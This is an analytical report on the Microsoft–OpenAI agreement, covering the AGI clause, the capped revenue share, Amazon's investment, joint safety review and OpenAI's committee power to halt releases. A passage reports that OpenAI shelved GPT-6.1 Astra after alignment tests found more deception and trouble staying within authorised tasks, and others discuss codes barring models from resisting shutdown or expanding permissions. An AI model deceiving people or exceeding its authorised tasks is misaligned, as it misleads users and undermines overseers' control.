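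Microsoft has begun to use its own models in place of OpenAI's. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported in July that Microsoft had switched some app features to its own models from those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude. In the summer of 2025, before the October agreement, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna responded to customer complaints about Copilot by asking Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna recalled, according to a report in The Information cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Copilot now divides tasks among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Buying Anthropic's models is different from developing AGI "in partnership with third parties". Microsoft's joint project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, comes closer to a development partnership, but it aims to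 produce a model for healthcare.

### Microsoft's limits on autonomy

Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence" and presents it as more limited than AGI. When Suleyman announced the team, he ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", as quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Creates a Superintelligence Team in Microsoft AI*. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". But he also told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go "as fast as possible" within the limits of safety.

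This goal could matter under the contract, which defines AGI as highly autonomous. The thresholds apply when Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP "to develop AGI", and Microsoft could argue that a system with strict limits on its autonomy is not AGI. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a system able to complete a month's work without help is highly autonomous in the ordinary sense, even if it stops as soon as someone tells it to.

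In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft says Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model that breaks the code has failed even if it completes its task. Models also may not set goals outside their assigned task or expand their own permissions, according to Baller Alert's *Microsoft Limits AI Autonomy After OpenAI Warning*. Microsoft does not yet train models on the code and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

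The code covers how Microsoft's own models should behave, not how large they may be, so it can't replace the thresholds in the contract. Microsoft can also rewrite the code at any time, but it would need OpenAI's agreement to relax a threshold.

### The thresholds after April 2026

The thresholds were to apply until AGI was declared, but neither company appears to have said whether the April 2026 amendment kept, changed or removed them. Microsoft's behaviour does not show whether they still apply, because its models seem too small to reach them and, according to Microsoft, do not use OpenAI's IP.

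The companies may have dropped the thresholds along with the rest of the AGI terms, or replaced the declaration with a fixed date. A declaration no longer affects the revenue share or exclusivity. If the companies kept the October wording, and verification would no longer end Microsoft's research rights early, the main contractual effect of declaring AGI would be to free Microsoft from the thresholds. OpenAI would then have a reason never to declare AGI, and Microsoft could remain under a limit meant to be temporary for as long as it used OpenAI's technology.

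## Revenue sharing and the removal of the AGI trigger in April 2026

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to want AGI verified, because its payments to Microsoft would have ended once the expert panel verified it. The companies removed that trigger on 27 April 2026. They also capped OpenAI's payments and ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

### What each company paid the other

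OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information.

If both reports are right, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other $20 of every $100 it took in from selling OpenAI's models to businesses.

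OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue whether or not it makes a profit. If OpenAI sells a subscription for $100 and spends $85 providing the service, it owes Microsoft $20, which is $5 more than it has left. Mawson reports that market watchers count the payments among OpenAI's structural problems, alongside thin margins and continuing losses.

Microsoft also gets a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. In their joint statement of February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that the arrangement had always covered this revenue, but they did not explain how they calculate Microsoft's share. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for an OpenAI product and Amazon keeps $30, OpenAI might owe Microsoft a fifth of the $100 or a fifth of the $70 it receives.

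The effect of AGI on these payments has changed twice. Before October 2025, OpenAI excluded AGI from both the licence and its "commercial terms" with Microsoft. If the revenue share was one of those terms, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft nothing on sales of an AGI system but still a fifth of its revenue from older models.

The October agreement made verification harder to obtain but more valuable to OpenAI. Once the panel verified AGI, the revenue share would have ended for every product, including chatbots that were nowhere near AGI. The companies also said that OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period, which may mean that it would have kept paying for earlier sales after the panel's decision.

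Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is unchanged, but the total is now capped. Microsoft does not pay a revenue share to OpenAI.

### How the cap works

If the reported 20% is right, the new terms amount to a simple formula:

total paid = the smaller of the cap and 20% × R

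where R is all the revenue OpenAI must share up to the end of 2030. OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the cap. On 11 May 2026 The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters relayed the figure but could not verify it.

At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after bringing in $190 billion in revenue. The table applies this formula to three invented revenue forecasts and assumes that the cap counts payments from January 2026.

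| Assumed yearly revenue, 2026 to 2030 | Total revenue | 20% of the total | Paid under the cap | Cap reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25bn, $30bn, $35bn, $40bn, $45bn | $175bn | $35bn | $35bn | Never |
| $30bn, $50bn, $80bn, $120bn, $170bn | $450bn | $90bn | $38bn | End of March 2029 |
| $35bn, $80bn, $160bn, $280bn, $400bn | $955bn | $191bn | $38bn | June 2028 |

In the middle forecast, the cap saves OpenAI $52 billion. Microsoft would recover part of that indirectly, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI and that stake should be worth more if OpenAI keeps the money.

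In the middle forecast, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $16 billion under the October terms if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, which is $22 billion less than it owes under the current terms. It would have owed $90 billion if the panel had not verified AGI by the end of 2030. OpenAI would owe the same under both agreements if the panel verified AGI on the day OpenAI's revenue reached $190 billion, which in this forecast is at the end of March 2029.

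Leaving aside the money Microsoft no longer pays, OpenAI therefore gained from the change if it expected verification after that date and lost if it expected verification sooner. Accepting the change doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was far off. They may have expected AGI soon but doubted that the panel would verify it, or needed other parts of the deal more.

It is also unclear whether the cap counts what OpenAI paid before April 2026. If it does, and OpenAI had already paid $5 billion, OpenAI would reach the cap after paying another $33 billion, on $165 billion of further revenue.

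Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total revenue, but its accounts do not list the revenue-share payments separately. They were probably a minor part of the $24.1 billion. OpenAI would have needed revenue of $120 billion to owe $24 billion at 20%, and the highest forecast in the table puts its 2026 revenue at $35 billion. Most of the rest presumably came from cloud bills. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI.

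OpenAI's future cloud bills are also much larger than the reported cap. In October 2025, it committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. But Microsoft has to spend heavily on chips and electricity to provide those services, whereas collecting the revenue share costs it almost nothing.

### Amazon's investment and the quarrel over Azure

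On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The money was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment. OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, and agreed to use about two gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

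Amazon and OpenAI also planned to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a service on Amazon's cloud for running AI agents with OpenAI's models. The word "stateful" mattered because Azure had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's stateless APIs. A stateless API answers an application's prompt and the connection ends, while a stateful service keeps track of earlier work, so an agent can start a company's tax return on Monday and continue it on Tuesday.

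The difference is hard to define in practice, because a stateful service can consist of a memory attached to a series of separate model calls. Suppose Amazon's service stored the agent's notes on the tax return and sent them to an OpenAI model with each new instruction. OpenAI could describe the whole service as stateful and run it on Amazon's servers. Microsoft could reply that each call to the model was a stateless request. The February statement gave Microsoft's position some support, because in it the companies agreed that any stateless calls resulting from a collaboration with Amazon would run on Azure.

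In that statement Microsoft said it was "excited" about the partnership and that its agreements with OpenAI had always allowed for such collaborations. Unnamed sources described a dispute. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, relays a Financial Times report that Microsoft considered legal action because the Amazon deal might breach its contract. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell products on Amazon's cloud was the immediate reason for the April renegotiation, and that Altman and Nadella worked out the changes personally. Both accounts attribute the dispute to the Amazon deal, which makes that explanation fairly credible, although neither company has confirmed it.

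A lawsuit could have caused OpenAI to lose the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment as well as one product. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that the commitment to invest this money would end if Amazon's collaboration agreement with OpenAI ended. The agreement is not public, so it is unclear whether a court order in Microsoft's favour would have been enough to end it. But Amazon had reason to wait until the risk had passed, and according to 张 it agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated.

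The April amendment settled the quarrel, because OpenAI can now sell stateful and stateless services alike through any cloud provider.

### Whether Amazon's money depended on AGI

Before Amazon and OpenAI signed their deal, the press reported that it would have its own AGI trigger. The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that the investment could depend on an initial public offering (IPO) or AGI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon’s $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO* added that the condition would apply to the last $35 billion.

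The public can check part of this because Amazon filed its investment agreement with the US securities regulator, though with many passages redacted. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and would have to buy them if OpenAI went public or a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon redacted the definition of that event. In a later disclosure quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon referred to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" without listing them.

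Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his remark could be true even if the redacted milestone was AGI, because the reported trigger would have started a payment when AGI was reached, not stopped one. According to 张, the Financial Times described the condition as a major breakthrough in AI technology. The condition was therefore likely a technical milestone, but not necessarily AGI as defined in Microsoft's contract.

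Amazon chose to complete its investment without waiting for the condition to be met. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had neither gone public nor reached the milestone. OpenAI's confidential S-1 in June did not force Amazon to pay either, because Amazon's deadline would have fallen no earlier than five business days after a public S-1.

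Between February and April 2026, reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. If AGI was the milestone in OpenAI's contract with Amazon, reaching it would also have brought in $35 billion from Amazon.

### Why the companies dropped the trigger

The dispute over Amazon explains why OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April, but not why they changed the terms on AGI. They could have changed the hosting rules without changing the revenue share. Neither company has explained the AGI change, and press accounts of the talks focus on the cloud dispute.

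The companies probably agreed to the change because both wanted payments they could predict. They listed the amendment's aims as "flexibility, certainty" and the benefits of AI, and wrote that greater predictability would help them build and operate AI platforms. The Information reported that the cap could strengthen OpenAI's case to investors before a share offering, which some executives thought might come by the end of 2026. Parekh wrote that by late October the offering was expected in 2027.

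Investors would have found the October terms very hard to value, because to estimate OpenAI's payments to Microsoft they had to guess when unnamed experts would verify AGI under unpublished criteria. In the middle forecast, verification at the end of 2027 would have saved OpenAI $74 billion over the next three years. Under the April terms, investors need only a revenue forecast. If they are confident that revenue will exceed $190 billion by the end of 2030, they can use the reported cap as their estimate of total payments.

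The cap looks more like part of an exchange than a way to make payments predictable, since an uncapped 20% share until the end of 2030 is also easy to forecast. Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and the chance of much larger payments. In return, it no longer had to pay OpenAI for sales on Azure, and it could no longer lose its revenue share because of a panel's decision. How good a bargain this was for Microsoft depends mainly on how much it earns from OpenAI's models on Azure, which it does not disclose.

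### How far the text supports "the AGI clause is dead"

The April announcement never mentions AGI. Willison qualified his conclusion with "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase about technology progress an "apparent reference" to the AGI clause.

The Decoder reported, less carefully, that the clause was gone and that Microsoft would have its licence through 2032 "regardless of how far the technology advances". The second claim is probably true, since from October 2025 the licence had covered models made after AGI. But the companies did not say so in their announcement, where the phrase about technology progress applies only to OpenAI's payments.

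The text on OpenAI's revenue-share payments is about as clear as it could be without naming AGI. "Technology progress" is broader than AGI, so OpenAI could not stop paying by announcing some other achievement, such as superintelligence or a fully automated researcher.

It is less clear how the amendment affected Microsoft's research rights and the compute thresholds on its own models. In February, the companies said that the panel and the definition of AGI had not changed. They could easily have repeated this in April if it were still true, so their silence is some evidence that the panel is gone too, but they may have just left out terms that did not change. The AGI clause no longer applies to the revenue share or exclusivity, and it is reasonable to guess that it no longer applies to anything else.

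### Was removing the trigger a good idea?

The case for removing the AGI trigger is that a great deal of money depended on a vague definition. In the middle forecast, OpenAI stood to save tens of billions of dollars by persuading the panel that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose the same amount. OpenAI therefore still had a financial motive to declare AGI after the panel was added.

The trigger also made it risky for OpenAI to talk about its own technology. Because it was removed in April 2026, Brockman could give his opinion that "the AGI era" had begun that September without raising doubts about Microsoft's income. OpenAI can now also publish a scale of AI progress, or admit that a model falls short of AGI, without affecting what it owes Microsoft.

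The case against removal starts from the original clause's purpose, which was to keep a commercial partner from getting AGI. Willison quotes a 2023 hypothetical by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped returns and goes back to working for humanity. The investors are unhappy but have "no legal recourse". If that happened today, Microsoft could use the superintelligence through 2032, collect its share of the revenue up to the cap and keep its stock.

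However, most of this change dates from the October 2025 agreement. In April 2026 the companies removed what was left, mainly the panel's power to end OpenAI's payments.

The reported cap also limits how much that last change matters. If OpenAI earned $1 trillion by the end of 2030 because it had built AGI, the $38 billion cap would be less than 4% of its revenue. Microsoft's stake of about 25% has no such cap or end date, so it gives more reason for concern than the revenue share does to anyone who worries that a single company will collect too much of the wealth from AGI.

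Non-exclusivity now lets OpenAI license an AGI system to several companies, which makes the effect on the public harder to judge. It could reduce the risk that one company will control AGI, but it could also increase the risk that a dangerous system will spread, because each new licensee could hold another copy of the weights.

Ending the link between AGI and the revenue share was probably an improvement, because the payments gave both companies a reason to misjudge whether AGI had been reached, which was already hard to determine. But the April announcement doesn't include a new trigger better suited to safety. The companies could, for example, have agreed to restrict access to any model that could copy itself to other computers without permission or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Outside experts could test for these abilities more easily than they could measure "most economically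 valuable work", and neither company's payments would have to depend on the result.

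## Whether OpenAI can keep a frontier model from Microsoft

OpenAI can hold back a finished model by refusing to release it to the public, refusing to give Microsoft a copy, or trying to stop Microsoft from releasing a copy it already has. The table shows what the known terms allow in each period. The October 2025 and April 2026 terms come from the companies' summaries, and the earlier ones come from OpenAI's website, a British regulator, Microsoft and the press.

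| Decision | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not releasing a model to the public | No known term required a release | No known term required a release | No known term requires a release |
| Not giving a model to Microsoft | Possible if OpenAI's board declared it AGI; otherwise Microsoft's licence seems to have covered it | Licence covered AGI too, and internal-only models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030 | Licence covers models through 2032; internal-only models unclear |
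| Stopping Microsoft from releasing a model | Joint safety review of unknown legal force | "Appropriate safety guardrails", probably only for models made after AGI | Guardrails not mentioned |

It is easiest to establish that OpenAI can keep a model from the public. OpenAI owes Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, so it owes nothing for a model it never sells, and the companies have not announced any minimum payment. In April 2026 OpenAI promised that its products would ship first on Azure, but that promise does not require it to release a model.

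Whether OpenAI can keep a model from Microsoft is harder to assess, because Microsoft can hold a licence to a model without having its weights. OpenAI might have to deliver the weights when training ends, when it releases the model or whenever Microsoft asks. If it has to deliver them only at release, it can keep a model from Microsoft by never releasing it.

Neither company has published the rule for delivering models to Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and wanted to be sure of getting the resulting technology. Microsoft is therefore unlikely to have accepted a licence without some way to obtain the models.

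Microsoft would also have a good chance of learning that an unreleased model existed. It won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs, according to Piedmont Exedra. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, Microsoft could place 500. OpenAI may be able to keep them away from its most sensitive projects, but hiding a major training run from so many people would be difficult.

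OpenAI gained a practical advantage in 2025, when Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power and later its right of first refusal. OpenAI can now train and run a model on another company's servers. Its obligations to Microsoft under the licence are the same, but Microsoft would have to ask for a copy, and perhaps sue for one, because the model would not already be in Microsoft's data centres.

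### A model used only inside OpenAI

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could not keep a model from Microsoft just by not releasing it, because Microsoft's rights to research IP covered internal models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030. If OpenAI had built AGI for internal use only and the panel had verified it, Microsoft's rights to the system would probably have ended, but if OpenAI had sold the same system to the public, Microsoft could have used it through 2032. OpenAI could therefore keep AGI from Microsoft only by keeping it from everyone else. That might have suited a lab that thought its system too dangerous to release, but not one that wanted to give it to hospitals and universities without giving it to its largest investor.

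As under the original clause, OpenAI could not keep a dangerous model from Microsoft if the model fell short of AGI. The panel could not have verified such a model as AGI, so Microsoft would have had rights to it through 2030, however long OpenAI kept it in-house.

Whether OpenAI can keep a frontier model from Microsoft since April 2026 depends on what happened to the research terms, which the companies left out of their summary. If those terms survived, Microsoft still has rights to internal models until 2030 at the latest. If the companies deleted the research category, its models may have dropped out of the licence, or they may have become ordinary "models", which would give Microsoft rights to them through 2032, two years longer than under the research terms.

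### GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October and that was expected to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

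Microsoft probably has a stronger claim to GPT-6.1 Astra than to a model OpenAI built only for research. The October terms put a model in the research category if OpenAI "intended" it only for internal use or research, and OpenAI plainly intended to release this one. Microsoft could then use GPT-6.1 Astra through 2032, as it can any ordinary model, unless the contract covers only models that OpenAI has released.

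OpenAI could argue that its intention changed when it shelved the model. If that argument worked, OpenAI could shorten Microsoft's rights to any new model by cancelling its launch, which Microsoft's lawyers had good reason to prevent. Nothing the companies have published suggests that failing a safety test removes a model from the licence.

The second case is the model that produced OpenAI's October mathematics papers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Publishing the results did not release the model. If OpenAI plans to sell the model after further testing, Microsoft's licence probably covers it as an ordinary model. If OpenAI built it only as a research tool, Microsoft's claim depends on whether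 the research terms survived the April amendment.

There appears to be no public report that Microsoft received either model, asked for one or objected to OpenAI's decision. Microsoft may still have had a right to them. It had little commercial reason to fight over GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses would want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

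Microsoft would have more reason to want the mathematics model, because it could use it in its own research. But Microsoft may already have a copy, since neither company would ordinarily announce a delivery. A serious dispute would probably have leaked, as those over the AGI clause and Amazon did, so Microsoft most likely either has what it wants or has chosen not to insist on a copy.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

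Before 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI used the procedures of a joint Deployment Safety Board to decide whether a model was safe to release. Microsoft traces these procedures to 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold was to go through a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a Microsoft product. Reviewers also looked for abilities that the model had not yet shown. Microsoft says the companies used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

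On paper, this gave OpenAI a say in what Microsoft did with OpenAI's models. But Microsoft describes a review rather than a veto, and does not explain what happened if the companies' representatives disagreed or whether either company would breach the contract by going ahead without approval.

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, reportedly without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times he had heard about the lack of approval from others. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March 2023. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, by Kokotajlo's account, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

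Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft later confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article is based on a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to the investigation, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test.

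Former employees and directors are the main sources for OpenAI's side of the story. The New Yorker, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

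*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Windows Central repeats the Journal's version, so those two accounts probably share a source. The New Yorker passage calls the model "an early version of ChatGPT", not GPT-4. The accounts agree more closely on the missing approval than on the model. If Madhyamam is right about Microsoft's confirmation, that would also settle which model was tested.

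The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to be careful about adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. OpenAI may have had a right to object and decided not to use it because Microsoft had just invested $10 billion, so this does not prove that OpenAI lacked the power to stop the launch.

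OpenAI's leaders did not always treat the joint review as binding either. In winter 2022, Altman told the board the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, was asked to assume this was true and said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports.

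The joint Deployment Safety Board could restrain Microsoft only if Microsoft submitted its plans and OpenAI was willing to insist on the board's decisions. By most accounts, neither happened in India. The companies' October 2025 and April 2026 summaries of their agreement do not mention the board, so it is unclear whether it still has a role.

### Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI

Microsoft had a formal power to block some of OpenAI's decisions, but the known examples concern OpenAI's corporate structure, not the release of a model. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft had effective approval rights over OpenAI's major corporate transactions. At one point Microsoft had contributed 98% of the capital in the for-profit company. Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request, according to GeekWire.

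That record offers limited reassurance, because a company that needs an investor's approval will usually find out what the investor wants before making a formal request, and will drop or change a plan that has no chance. In 2025, for example, Microsoft consented to OpenAI's restructuring as part of an agreement that also gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI. Microsoft's power to refuse shaped that agreement even though it did not refuse.

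One of Microsoft's approval rights affected a safety promise in OpenAI's Charter. Under this promise, known as "merge and assist", OpenAI would stop competing with another lab and help it if that lab came close to building AGI safely first. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, made keeping the promise his first safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. Tech Brew reports that as the deal was closing, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. The New Yorker quotes Amodei: "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." In its account, Altman denied that the provision existed and Amodei read it aloud to him, though Altman does not remember this.

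Amodei's figure is an exaggeration, because OpenAI could have stopped competing and lent its researchers to the other lab without merging with it. But the other lab might also have wanted OpenAI's models, and from 2023 at the latest, Microsoft's exclusive licence would have made it hard for OpenAI to share them. The April 2026 amendment removed that obstacle by making the licence non-exclusive.

According to Waters (2026), in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*, Nadella distinguished in court between using OpenAI's technology, which the agreement allowed Microsoft to do, and running OpenAI, which it did not. The distinction mattered to Musk's lawsuit, which tried to hold Microsoft partly responsible for what OpenAI had become. It is less reassuring if the concern is a dangerous model, because Microsoft can release an OpenAI model without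 controlling the company if it has a copy and permission to use it. Intellectual property rights can provide both.

Microsoft's control over OpenAI's decisions would matter if Microsoft wanted to force OpenAI itself to release a model. Piedmont Exedra's coverage of Nadella's testimony mentions a right to participate in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. Shelving a flagship product surely affects commercialisation, but a right to participate may be only a right to be heard. The decisions listed in OpenAI's 2019 memo, such as mergers and dissolution, are also of a different kind from shelving a product. It is unclear which of Microsoft's approval rights, if any, survived the 2025 restructuring.

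### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, can stop OpenAI's releases. This power is better documented than any of Microsoft's rights. The main source is a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring closed. Unlike the Microsoft contract, it is public in full. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

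The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within OpenAI's own limits for acceptable risk. OpenAI also agreed to have the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, and to give California's attorney general a copy.

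On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They could not defend a risky release on the grounds that Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of the company, would profit from it, or give Microsoft a dangerous model just to keep it happy. They could probably consider the cost of a lawsuit if it threatened OpenAI's ability to pursue its mission.

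The committee is only partly independent of the people it oversees. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the corporation's board. But when the restructuring closed, the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards were identical except for him, as former OpenAI employee Page Hedley pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Most of the nonprofit's directors would therefore have had to enforce a halt against a corporation they also governed. OpenAI promised the two attorneys general that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

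Kolter has a better right to information than the board had during the India episode. He may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information they get. This would help if managers told the corporation's directors about a breach but not the nonprofit, though not if they told neither, which is roughly what McCauley and her colleagues seem to have faced.

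Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the new structure contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. It counts the committee's power to halt a release among the most important concessions. It is unclear whether the committee has ever used this power. Jain's comments about GPT-6.1 Astra refer to company standards, so OpenAI's managers may have shelved the model before the committee needed to act.

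### Whether a halt would bind Microsoft

The committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". Microsoft is not a controlled affiliate, because owning part of OpenAI does not put Microsoft under OpenAI's control. The California memorandum applies only to its parties, OpenAI and the attorney general, so California could not use it to stop Microsoft from releasing a model that the committee had halted.

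The committee could, however, tell OpenAI not to give Microsoft the model. Handing the weights to another company is arguably a "release", and it is almost certainly an action relating to security, over which the committee has an approval right. The committee is therefore most powerful before delivery, when it needs to control only OpenAI's behaviour.

Such an order would not necessarily excuse OpenAI from a promise to deliver, because a company generally cannot escape a contract just because one of its own committees objects. Microsoft could sue for money or ask a judge to order delivery. US courts often consider the public interest before ordering delivery, so a judge might refuse to make OpenAI hand over a model its safety committee considered dangerous. OpenAI could then keep the model but might still have to pay Microsoft compensation, and the amount would be unpredictable.

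The companies may have avoided this problem by writing the committee's powers into their own agreement. They announced that agreement the day after OpenAI signed the California memorandum, and Microsoft must have known about a review that had lasted a year. But neither company has mentioned such a term, and the only published wording that could include one is the October summary's mention of safety guardrails.

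An "appropriate" guardrail could be a rule that Microsoft may not release a model while OpenAI's committee has halted it. A model too dangerous for ChatGPT would then also be barred from Copilot. Microsoft might have resisted giving OpenAI that power over its products. A milder rule would require Microsoft to use the same filters and monitoring as OpenAI. This could work well for a model that OpenAI sells, but a shelved model might have no finished safeguards for Microsoft to copy.

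The effect of guardrails on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would depend on their details. A filter that blocks questions about weapons would do little to stop a model from deceiving its users. A suitable guardrail might require a person to approve each important action, or forbid Microsoft from putting the model in a product. But the October requirement probably covered only models made after AGI, and no panel is known to have verified AGI. Unless the guardrails covered every model, Microsoft could have held a licence to GPT-6.1 Astra with no published safety condition.

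The delivery date could matter more than any of this. Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 April that it deceives its testers. If OpenAI had to deliver the weights within 30 days of finishing training, Microsoft would already have had them for almost three weeks. OpenAI could ask Microsoft not to use them, but if Microsoft refused, OpenAI might have to prove in court that a release would break the contract. If OpenAI only had to deliver the weights when it released the model, the committee's halt would keep the model from both Microsoft and the public. If the reports about India are right, Microsoft was running GPT-4 in a public product in 2022, months before OpenAI released it.

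## Whether the terms press OpenAI to keep its pace

OpenAI can delay or reduce the training of more capable models without breaking any published term of its agreement with Microsoft. The summaries that OpenAI published in October 2025 and April 2026 contain no training schedule, release date or penalty for delay. The agreement can still influence OpenAI's pace through what OpenAI pays Microsoft, when Microsoft's rights end, and what Microsoft could do during a delay.

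### Schedules and duties of effort

A contract can push a company to work quickly without setting a deadline. Some technology contracts have milestones, which trigger a payment or a right when the developer delivers something. Others require the developer to make "reasonable efforts" to finish. Under a reasonable-efforts duty, OpenAI could probably defend a pause to fix a genuine safety problem, but it would be harder to defend stopping research for years because selling old models had become more profitable.

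The 36-page contract from 2019 is the only version outsiders could check for a duty to keep pace. Coverage of its release, including *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, quotes the definition of AGI but no milestone or duty of effort. This is only weak evidence that the contract contains neither, because reporters wanted the definition and could easily have passed over a routine clause about effort. The companies replaced the contract in 2021 and 2023, so a duty from 2019 would bind OpenAI today only if they had carried it over.

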